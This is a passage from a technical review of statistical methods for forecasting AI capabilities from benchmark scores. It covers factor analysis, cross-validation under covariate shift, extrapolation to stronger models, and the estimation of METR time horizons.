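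The problem is worse with only a handful of frontier AI models. If $n$ errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of their RMSE is roughly the RMSE divided by $\sqrt{2n}$. For ten errors, that is 22% of the RMSE, while the runner-up in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues had an RMSE only 16% above the winner's. Using six benchmarks gives more than ten errors, but each AI model's errors across them are far from independent.

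Splits by developer have few and unequal groups. The 84 AI models in the BenchPress table come from 13 developers. OpenAI made 20 of them, and three developers made one each. Holding out OpenAI removes nearly a quarter of the rows, so the test also measures the effect of having less data. Backtests also vary in how much data is available. BenchPress had 23 earlier AI models to learn from when it predicted DeepSeek-R1, and 59 when it predicted GPT-5.1.

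Using the plentiful random splits to shortlist methods for the realistic test reduces the chance that a poor method wins that test by luck, but it can also exclude the best methods. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, the top three methods on the random split included none of the five that did best on stronger AI models. The plain average ranked tenth of 11 on the random split but second on stronger AI models. Simple baselines should therefore be included in the realistic test even when they do badly on random splits.

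## When structural and predictive criteria disagree

A capability index uses one number per AI model, the observational scaling law of Ruan and colleagues uses three, and the structured capabilities model of Kearns uses five. An analyst choosing among them must decide how many of these numbers, or factors, the scores justify. Under a structural criterion, the analyst looks for separate factors in the correlations among the benchmarks. Under a predictive criterion, the analyst hides some scores and checks whether extra factors help to recover them. The two criteria often disagree, and the choice matters most for AI models with uneven abilities.

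### Rules for counting factors

Most structural rules start from principal components. The standardized scores on $p$ benchmarks have a total variance of $p$, which PCA divides among $p$ components. Each component's variance is its eigenvalue. If the benchmarks were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1, apart from chance variation, and if they were identical, the first would be $p$ and the rest 0.

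The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. But in a small sample even unrelated benchmarks correlate by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis allows for this. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe a common version:

1. Shuffle each column of the score matrix separately, which destroys the correlations between benchmarks.
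2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, and repeat many times.
3. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue is above, say, the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalues.
4. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second-largest shuffled ones, and so on, stopping at the first factor that fails.

If the scores of $n$ AI models on $p$ benchmarks were pure noise, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be roughly $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses this value as its threshold for keeping a factor. With 12 benchmarks, the threshold is 1.8 for 96 AI models but 3.7 for 14, so in the smaller sample even the first factor must explain nearly a third of all the variance to pass. With thousands of AI models, chance correlations are tiny, so even very minor factors pass.

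The rules can suggest very different numbers of factors for the same data. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) applies several of them to one set of measurements of computer programs. Parallel analysis suggests 21 factors, the Kaiser rule 5, and theory 6. The scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues in which the analyst looks for a bend, suggests between 2 and 7. The same rule can also give different results for different score matrices. Parallel analysis kept 5 factors for the 19 reasoning tasks that Kearns studied, but only 1 for the 156 AI models and 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

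One very large factor can also hide smaller ones, a problem called shadowing. Shuffling treats all of a column's variance as noise, including the part from the large factor, so the threshold for the second factor is too high. Dobriban and Owen therefore subtract the first factor before testing for a second.

Even the correct number of factors may not be the best number for prediction. According to *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015), parallel analysis and the other classical rules aim to find the true number. Dobriban and Owen point out that an analyst who wants to remove noise from the data may do best with far fewer factors, because a real factor can be too weak to estimate.

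### Two tests of the same economic benchmarks

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied both criteria to one set of scores to determine whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that general tests miss. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is supposed to measure.

The scores came from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard in July 2026. They covered 96 configurations, each an AI model at one effort setting, with results on all 12 benchmarks. Four benchmarks were economic. GDPval compares pieces of professional work head to head, Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether an AI model can use tools to serve simulated customers. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

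Zhu specified four hypotheses in advance, the second in two parts. According to the study's own file records, the plan predates the data by 59 minutes, but it was deposited publicly later.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | 74.5%; met |
| 2a. That factor follows release date | $R^2$ of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505; met |
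| 2b. Removing the date trend shrinks it | A drop of at least 15 points | 14.9 (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7); missed |
| 3. The economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40 | Only one factor kept; missed |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain above zero, and a gain on most of the four | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), three of four; met |

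The structural analysis indicated one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, while the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The Kaiser rule also gave one factor, but BIC gave four.

Shadowing may have affected this result. The 11 eigenvalues after the first sum to only 2.47, an average of 0.22. If this remaining variance were noise spread evenly over the benchmarks, its largest eigenvalue would be about 0.22 × 1.83 = 0.41, less than half the observed second eigenvalue of 0.91. Parallel analysis with the first factor subtracted would therefore probably keep a second factor, unless a single unusual benchmark produces most of the remaining variance.

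Zhu also extracted three factors, which the rule did not support. After adjustment for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But even this factor is not specifically economic, because Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), which Zhu classed as scientific coding, and a knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers (0.69) also loaded mainly on it.

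For the predictive test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. He used five-fold cross-validation with nested tuning and re-estimated the factors in each training set. Each error below is an average over the four targets, in standard deviations of the target, for the best of four regression methods with those predictors.

| Predictors | Held-out RMSE | $R^2$ |
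|---|---|---|
| Release timing and size | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Mean of the other 11 scores | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First of the three rotated factors | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| All three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors and other facts about the AI model | 0.438 | 0.800 |

Predicting from three factors instead of the mean index reduced squared error by 0.037, about a sixth. The reduction was clear for every target except τ²-Bench, whose interval included zero. It was nearly the same (0.038) when Zhu kept one row per AI model. The reduction was 0.021 with two factors, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. On this matrix, parallel analysis selects one factor and BIC selects four, while held-out error is slightly lower with five than with four.

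The second component accounts for under 8% of the variance. Parallel analysis can't distinguish a share that small from chance in 96 rows, but the component can still improve predictions, and a paired comparison of errors can detect even a small improvement.

### Where the gain comes from

The first factor in the table accounts for most of the shared variance but predicts almost nothing, probably because of how Zhu calculated the factor scores. The rotation in this study changed what each factor represents and allowed the factors to correlate, so general ability appears in all of them. To get the scores used for prediction, Zhu multiplied the usual correlated scores by the inverse of the factors' correlation matrix. This removes most of what each factor shares with the others, including general ability.

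Take two factors, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that correlate at 0.7. The first score becomes

$$\frac{f_1 - 0.7f_2}{1 - 0.7^2} = 1.96f_1 - 1.37f_2$$

An AI model two standard deviations above average on both factors gets a first score of 1.18. A weaker AI model, with 1 on the first factor and 0.2 on the second, gets 1.69. The first score alone is therefore a poor measure of overall strength, but a linear regression on all the scores can recover general ability.

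This is why the choice of baseline matters. Zhu at one point names the first-factor predictor as the baseline, but measures the reported gain of 0.037 against the mean index. Against the first factor, the gain would be about 0.715, nearly twenty times as large, mostly because of how the scores were calculated.

The mean index is a much fairer baseline, but beating it does not prove that there is a second capability. Suppose there is only one factor, and three benchmarks load on it at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, as in the earlier factor-model example. Their plain average has a squared correlation of 0.845 with the factor, compared with 0.875 for the best weighted average. For a target that loads at 0.9, the better weights alone reduce the squared error by 0.025. The effect would usually be smaller with eleven benchmarks, but it may account for part of the 0.037. The natural comparison would be the score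 from a one-factor model, which the study does not include.

The gain also depends on the regression method. It was 0.037 with ridge and 0.036 with the elastic net, but using three factors instead of the mean index raised the squared error by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for boosted trees, with increases on all four targets. Trees already fitted slightly worse than ridge on the mean index, and their RMSE rose to roughly 0.7 with three factors. A tree splits on one score at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a weighted sum of three, and each training set had only about 77 rows. The higher error with trees is therefore weak evidence against a second capability. But an analyst who has already chosen a random forest would be right to use the single index.

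When one economic benchmark was the target, the other three stayed among the predictors, so τ²-Bench, for example, helped to predict τ³-Banking. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test. The gain was also slightly larger for the eight non-economic benchmarks, at 0.048 on average, so whatever the mean index leaves out is not specific to economic work.

### Good fit and good prediction

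Another structural criterion is how closely a factor model reproduces the observed correlations. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures the total misfit, and $d$ is the number of variances and covariances the model must reproduce minus the number of free parameters. A lower RMSEA is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model with no correlations, and its best value is 1. Social scientists usually accept an RMSEA of up to 0.10 and a CFI of at least 0.90.

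*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six factor structures by fit and by prediction, using the answers of more than 4,000 AI models to questions from six benchmarks. The AUC in the table is measured on held-out answers. It is the chance that a factor model gives a higher prediction for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

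| Assumed structure | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

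The structure with the best fit predicts much worse than the one with the worst fit. The best-fitting structure has extra correlations, which make it easier to fit chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues tested for this by assigning questions to benchmarks at random, and found that the flexible structures could still fit well. They chose the general factor with uncorrelated benchmark factors, which both fits and predicts well.

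Kearns also reports both kinds of evidence, but for different sets of methods. The first two rows below use scores on the logit scale. The last column is the average squared error on held-out tasks, also on the logit scale.

| Method | RMSEA | CFI | AIC | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model | 0.062 | 0.984 | 222,038 | – |
| Structured capabilities model | 0.068 | 0.978 | 218,743 | 1.156 |
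| Observational scaling law | – | – | – | 1.473 |
| Size alone | – | – | – | 3.561 |

The latent factor model has the better RMSEA and CFI, while the structured model, which adds each AI model's size, has the better AIC. RMSEA and CFI measure how well a model reproduces the variances and covariances in the data. For the latent factor model, these are the 190 variances and covariances among the 19 reasoning tasks. The structured model is also assessed on each task's relation to size, which adds 19 numbers to reproduce but only five coefficients, so its fit is slightly worse. AIC improves when the observed scores are more likely under the model, and including size makes them more likely.

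To measure held-out errors, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each AI model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a regression to the 80% of AI models with the lowest scores on the missing task and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The structured model had lower errors than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but one task, about ordering events in time, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. Kearns found no significant difference (p = 0.64), but that p-value matches a test that ignores the pairing of errors by task. A paired test on the same errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still inconclusive.

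The comparison also cannot isolate the advantage of factors over principal components, because the structured model estimated capabilities from logit scores and size, while the scaling law used raw scores without size. The thesis reports no held-out error for the latent factor model, which had the best fit, so it does not show whether better fit came with better or worse prediction.

The latent factor model's largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance on raw scores, compared with 41% in the structured model. Kearns takes this difference as support for the suspicion that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size. But the latent factor model's largest factor also fell to 41% on logit scores, without any information about size, so the logit transform seems to explain most of the difference. In Zhu's data, the same transform raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The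 two studies extracted their factors differently, and because the share varies so much with the method, it is a poor guide to how many capabilities there are.

### A better curve for time horizons

The time horizon raises a similar question about a single curve. METR's usual method assumes that an AI model's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human working time rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. Their baseline was a version of METR's method in which all AI models share one slope:

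$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI model $j$ completes a task that takes a person time $t$. They compared it with two alternatives. The first replaces $\log_2 t$ with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which must never fall as $t$ rises. The second is an item response model that also gives every task its own difficulty. That difficulty depends on human time through a similar spline, on the family of related tasks, and on a remainder specific to the task.

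The second model also allows for repeated runs that give nearly the same result. When an AI model attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that the baseline would predict for independent runs. Ten runs on one task therefore provide much less information than ten runs on different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian used five-fold cross-validation and kept each of the 79 task families within one fold. They evaluated the predictions with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. One of these, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Another tests the 50% horizon directly by adding a half-point penalty for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one.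 Both alternatives beat the baseline in all 12 combinations of four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks.

Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models. Because the test held out tasks rather than AI models, it supports using the new curves to predict how these 26 AI models would do on other tasks of similar kinds and lengths, but it gives no direct evidence about how well the curves would predict a new AI model's performance.

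The fitted spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks across this range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published time horizons with the ability parameters $\alpha_j$ from their item response model. After rescaling, the two were almost identical ($R^2$ = 0.996), and METR's horizons were closer to these abilities than to the item response model's time horizons. METR's horizons may therefore measure relative ability on these tasks well, even where they are inaccurate as lengths of time.

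Whether success on the tasks represents software skill in general is a separate question. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a measure like the time horizon to be valid:

- The tasks represent real work.
- One ability per AI model and one difficulty per task are enough.
- Human time has a consistent meaning, and testers have measured it well.
- Human time predicts difficulty.
- Equal differences in the measure mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

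They assume the first three and examine the last two. The third is a substantial assumption because 29% of the tasks lack usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

### Neither criterion involves an outside target

Eigenvalues, fit measures and errors on held-out benchmarks give no information about a skill that the target needs but no benchmark tests, and neither does data on a stand-in test. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* adds that the number of significant eigenvalues is only a minimum for the number of capabilities, because it also misses any capability on which the AI models hardly differ. *BenchScope* (2026) likewise treats the number of dimensions as dependent on both the benchmark and the AI models tested, so it has to be recalculated as new models arrive.

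A factor can also pass both kinds of test without measuring the capability its name suggests. Newer AI models score higher on nearly everything, so a factor that reflected little more than how recent a model is would have high loadings and predict hidden scores well. Zhu found that release date accounts for half of the variance in the dominant factor. This is consistent with real progress, but also with developers getting better at the kinds of test that leaderboards use.

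When the target has been measured on some AI models, the analyst can choose the number of factors by held-out error on the target. The best number then depends on how much target data there is. Under the least-squares formula used earlier to compare numbers of folds, a regression fitted to 12 AI models has an expected squared error of $1.10\sigma^2$ with one predictor and $1.38\sigma^2$ with three. Three factors must therefore leave 20% less unexplained variance than one index to match its expected error. In Zhu's data the reduction was about 19%, after a correction for the size of the training sets. If the same relation held for a laboratory trial with results for only a dozen AI models, three factors would have no advantage over one index.

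## Predicting AI models stronger than or different from those in the data

Developers most want estimates for AI models stronger than any that testers have measured. The best AI models also improve quickly. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since then. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on that index. If testers last measured a target a year ago, the newest AI models are probably well outside the range of the data.

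This is case (b), and ordinary cross-validation cannot test an estimator there. Write $\ell(x)$ for an estimator's expected squared error on AI models with proxy scores $x$, and $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ for how common those scores are among the old AI models. With enough data, the cross-validated error approaches

$$\int \ell(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,dx$$

Where there are no old AI models, $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero, so the estimator's errors there don't affect the result, however large they are.

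### Extending the five-point example

In the earlier example with five AI models, the straight line had a lower leave-one-out cross-validation error than the quadratic, 2.69 against 3.87. Suppose a new AI model scores 8 on the index, while the strongest of the five scored 5. The line predicts a target score of 78.0 and the quadratic predicts 71.4. If the target score flattens as the index rises and the true score is 70, the quadratic is off by only 1.4 points and the line by 8, even though cross-validation ranked the quadratic worse. If the true score is 80, the line is closer, with an error of 2.0 against 8.6.

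Cross-validation's choice was sound here, because the quadratic's estimate at $x = 8$ is very unreliable. If the targets have noise variance $\sigma^2$, that noise alone gives an expected squared error of $3.7\sigma^2$ for the line and $41.5\sigma^2$ for the quadratic. Estimated from the line's residuals, $\sigma$ is about 2.2, so typical errors are about 4 points for the line and 14 points for the quadratic. An error as small as 1.4 points from the quadratic would have been due to chance.

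Distance from the data does not always change which estimator is better. Suppose the true relation is a straight line plus a bend $\gamma q(x)$, where $q(x) = (x-3)^2 - 2$. The line's expected squared error minus the quadratic's is then

$$q(x)^2\left(\gamma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{14}\right)$$

This difference has the same sign at every $x$, so if the bend is too slight for the quadratic to be worth fitting among the old AI models, it is also too slight at $x = 8$. But the difference, and therefore the harm from choosing the wrong regression model, is 189 times as large at $x = 8$ as it is on average over the old AI models, because $q(x)^2$ is 529 at $x = 8$ and averages 2.8 over the old AI models.

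The better estimator changes only if the true curve has some other shape, such as one that is nearly linear up to 5 and then levels off. Benchmark scores often level off this way as they approach the maximum.

### Covariate shift and reweighted cross-validation

Under covariate shift, the new AI models have different proxy scores from the old ones, but the relation between proxies and target stays the same. A curve that levels off after $x = 5$ is an example, because it would have levelled off for the old AI models too if any had been strong enough. Under concept shift, the relation changes, so a new AI model has a different target value from an old one with the same proxy scores.

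Masashi Sugiyama, Matthias Krauledat and Klaus-Robert Müller proposed a correction for covariate shift in 2007, called importance-weighted cross-validation. It relies on multiplying and dividing by the same density:

$$\int \ell(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,dx$$

The left side is the error on new AI models, which the analyst wants to know. The right side is an average over old AI models, with each error multiplied by the weight $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. The analyst can therefore estimate the error on new AI models from the held-out errors on old ones:

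$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\left(t_i - \hat{t}_{(-i)}\right)^2$$

Suppose that 10% of new AI models score 3 on the index, 30% score 4 and 60% score 5. One fifth of the old AI models have each of these scores, so dividing the new shares by one fifth gives weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The two weakest AI models get a weight of zero. The weighted errors are 3.09 for the line and 4.90 for the quadratic, so weighting increases the line's advantage.

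The correction leaves less data for ranking the estimators. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is a common measure of how much remains, and here it is 2.2 AI models instead of five. In the extreme case where every new AI model scores 4, the quadratic does better, 3.36 to 3.43, but the comparison uses only one old AI model.

The method fails completely at $x = 8$, because its derivation requires $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ to be above zero wherever $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ is. If all the new AI models score 8 and no old one does, all five weights are zero, and so is the weighted error of every estimator.

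An analyst can hide this failure by assuming smooth densities. Suppose the old scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 2, and the new scores follow one with mean 8 and the same variance. The weight then grows by a factor of about 12 with each index point, so the fifth AI model receives 92% of the total weight. The method now ranks the estimators, but the ranking depends almost entirely on which one better predicted that AI model. A warning sign is that the average weight is 0.06, when it should be close to 1.

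### How the estimators extrapolate

When no old AI model resembles the new one, the estimate depends mostly on the shape that the estimator assumes. The table adds three more estimators to the five-point example, treating the target as a percentage. Two are S-curves, fitted as straight lines on a logit scale, with maximum scores of 100% and 70%. The third is the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the target of the closest old AI model, or averages the targets if several are equally close.

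| Estimator | Leave-one-out error | Estimate at $x = 8$ | Estimate at $x = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.69 | 78.0 | 116.4 |
| S-curve, maximum 70% | 3.66 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| Quadratic | 3.87 | 71.4 | 93.8 |
| S-curve, maximum 100% | 5.68 | 83.6 | 97.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 6.65 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

The straight line has the lowest held-out error, but it predicts an impossible score at $x = 12$. The S-curves avoid impossible scores, but their estimates are not always lower than the line's. At $x = 8$, the S-curve with a maximum of 100% gives a higher estimate because an S-curve is steepest at half its maximum and the old scores end just below 50%.

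The two S-curves come within four points of all five old scores, yet they differ by 18 points at $x = 8$. Scores from the lower half of an S-curve contain little information about its maximum. An analyst can sometimes learn the maximum in another way, for example by checking how many of the test's questions have faulty answers.

The shape of a low-rank method's predictions depends on the scale it uses. Without its correction for particular strengths, BenchPress would estimate about 84 at $x = 8$, close to the estimate from the S-curve with a maximum of 100%, because both use the logit scale. The correction can only combine patterns of strengths and weaknesses that occur in the score matrix. If a new AI model has a kind of strength that the matrix doesn't contain, the method partly leaves it out or treats it as one of the existing patterns.

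Random forests, like the nearest-neighbour method, cannot predict a value above the highest in their training data, so they will nearly always underestimate a stronger AI model if the target is still rising. The direction of that error is at least predictable, whereas the other methods can overestimate or underestimate.

### Predicting half a year ahead

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests predictions for later AI models when the easy test items no longer distinguish between them. It uses transcripts (full records of how an AI model solved each task) as well as scores, so its results are not direct evidence about regressions that use scores alone.

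The researchers grouped AI models by half-year of release and predicted each group's capabilities from the group before. In the main test, they did this for eight models from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, using seven or eight earlier models as references each time.

1. Call an item saturated if the three strongest reference AI models all solve it.
2. Fit an item response model to the remaining, harder items to measure every AI model's true capability.
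3. Give the prediction method only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated items.
4. Use the reference AI models, whose capabilities are known, to convert what the method finds into a capability estimate.

The scores-only baseline assigns every new AI model the average capability of the references. The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts for evidence of which AI model is more capable. The table gives mean squared errors in units of the item response scale.

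| Domain | Scores only | Simple features, such as transcript length | Numerical summary of the text (embedding) | Judging one transcript at a time | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

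Pairwise judging had about a fifth of the baseline's error, but the baseline was easy to beat because it assumes no progress in half a year. A stronger baseline would add the usual half-yearly gain to the average. When the methods were scored by how much probability they gave to the true capability, pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity.

The error of pairwise judging stayed about the same as the new AI models moved further above the strongest reference, while the errors of all the other methods grew. Pairwise judging also beat the baseline in coding on six closed AI models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge could not see their reasoning.

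The method was less stable over time. There was enough data in maths and science to repeat the test for each of the five half-years from early 2024 to early 2026. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of these ten tests: maths in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024.

The clearest failure came with the first reasoning models. For maths in early 2025, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.24 on three older-style AI models and 6.20 on five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, compared with a typical error of about 0.5 in the main test. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the mean squared error only to 3.37, and that reduction could be due to chance.

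This looks like concept shift. The judge handled larger capability gaps well in the main test, so greater strength probably doesn't explain the whole error. The researchers conclude that the relation between an AI model's transcripts and its capability had changed. A held-out test on AI models from 2024 could not have revealed this change because the references included no reasoning models.

### METR's time horizon as a target

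Time horizons are a good real test of these methods because analysts have repeatedly published predictions before METR measured the AI model. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. A task's length $d$ is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or an estimate if there are no reliable times. For each AI model, METR fits the curve

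$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log d)\big)$$

When $d = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is always shorter. Both horizons measure how long tasks take humans, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they can complete.

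The formula that Ho and colleagues use to convert their capability index into a time horizon, given earlier, had an $R^2$ of 0.85. Predicting from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, gave 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. They chose the AI models for validation at random, so the test did not require predicting later AI models from earlier ones. For GPT-5 at high effort, the strongest AI model in their table, the formula gives 181 minutes, while METR's figure for GPT-5 was 137 minutes.

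Predictions for later releases were less accurate. In December 2025 Epoch AI used its index to predict the horizons of three new AI models, and Aigazine reported an $R^2$ of 0.92 between the index and METR's results. The table compares the predictions with METR's figures as of March 2026.

| AI model | Predicted from the index | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
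| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

All three predictions are within a factor of two of the measurements, but the AI model with the highest prediction had the lowest measurement. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the errors fit the pattern that Ho and colleagues found on a coding benchmark, where their index underestimated Claude models and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash.

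### How one added AI model changed an estimate

In February 2026 a forum post estimated the horizons of two new AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Its author refitted Epoch AI's index to ten hard benchmarks, then fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of METR's horizon, using eight AI models and giving more weight to the stronger ones. Opus 4.6 had scores on only four of the ten benchmarks and GPT-5.3-Codex on three, and only one benchmark had scores for both.

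The author had asked Twitter followers for their guesses, which averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The regression gave a similar estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex but a much higher one for Opus 4.6, mostly because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The author distrusted the higher estimate, suspecting that developers publish the scores that make their AI models look good, and guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6.

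Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and the author fitted everything again. Opus 4.6 fell slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex, although neither had any new scores. The reason is in the formula for the index. If an AI model scores $s$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, that score alone implies a capability of

$$C = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

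Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores lowered ARC-AGI-2's estimated difficulty, $D_b$, so the same high score from Opus 4.6 implied less capability. Opus 4.6 had only four scores, so little other evidence could offset the change.

METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and GPT-5.3-Codex at about half that, so the first fit had ranked the two correctly and the fit with more data had not. Cross-validating the line on the eight measured AI models would not have revealed this risk, because the change came from the new AI models' proxy scores.

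Later predictions were similarly sensitive to the index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an $R^2$ above 0.99 on the AI models used for fitting, and predicts time horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, this lowered the predictions to 15.4 and 33.8 hours.

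### What the measurement can settle

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of them are guesses. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit.

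Even the best single estimate depends on a choice of regression. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under several alternatives.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use one slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
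| Use only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only the private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on short tasks *lower* the horizon. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and with no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The version with one slope for all AI models had the lowest error when METR held out one family of tasks at a time. An analyst who chooses the version by cross-validation would compare the predictions with a horizon of about 8 hours instead of 12.

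Noise in the target does not necessarily favour any estimator. Let $m = t + \varepsilon$ be the measured log horizon, where $t$ is the true value and $\varepsilon$ is a measurement error with mean zero. If $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to $t$ and to the estimate $f(x)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m - f(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(t - f(x))^2\big] + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Every estimator's expected error rises by the same amount, so their ranking by expected error stays the same. But in any one comparison, the noise can easily exceed the difference between two estimators.

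The interval for Opus 4.6 gives an idea of how much data a reliable comparison would need. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours implies a standard deviation $s$ of about 0.64, or a factor of 1.9. Suppose that one estimator is always exactly right and another is always wrong by the same factor, with logarithm $\delta$. On each AI model, the difference between their squared errors has mean $\delta^2$ and standard deviation $2\delta s$. For the average difference to be two standard errors above zero, the number of AI models must be about

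$$n = \frac{16s^2}{\delta^2}$$

That is 14 AI models if the second estimator is wrong by a factor of 2, and 40 if it is wrong by a factor of 1.5. These figures assume independent errors, but METR uses the same tasks for every AI model. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI agents, all the measured horizons are too long, and testing more AI models does not correct that.

The result for Opus 4.6 is therefore very weak evidence about which estimator was best. The interval includes the followers' average guess of 7.9 hours, the post author's 8.7, and an estimate that uses no benchmark scores. According to Cotra, horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year through 2025. Continuing that trend from Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, gives about 6 hours.

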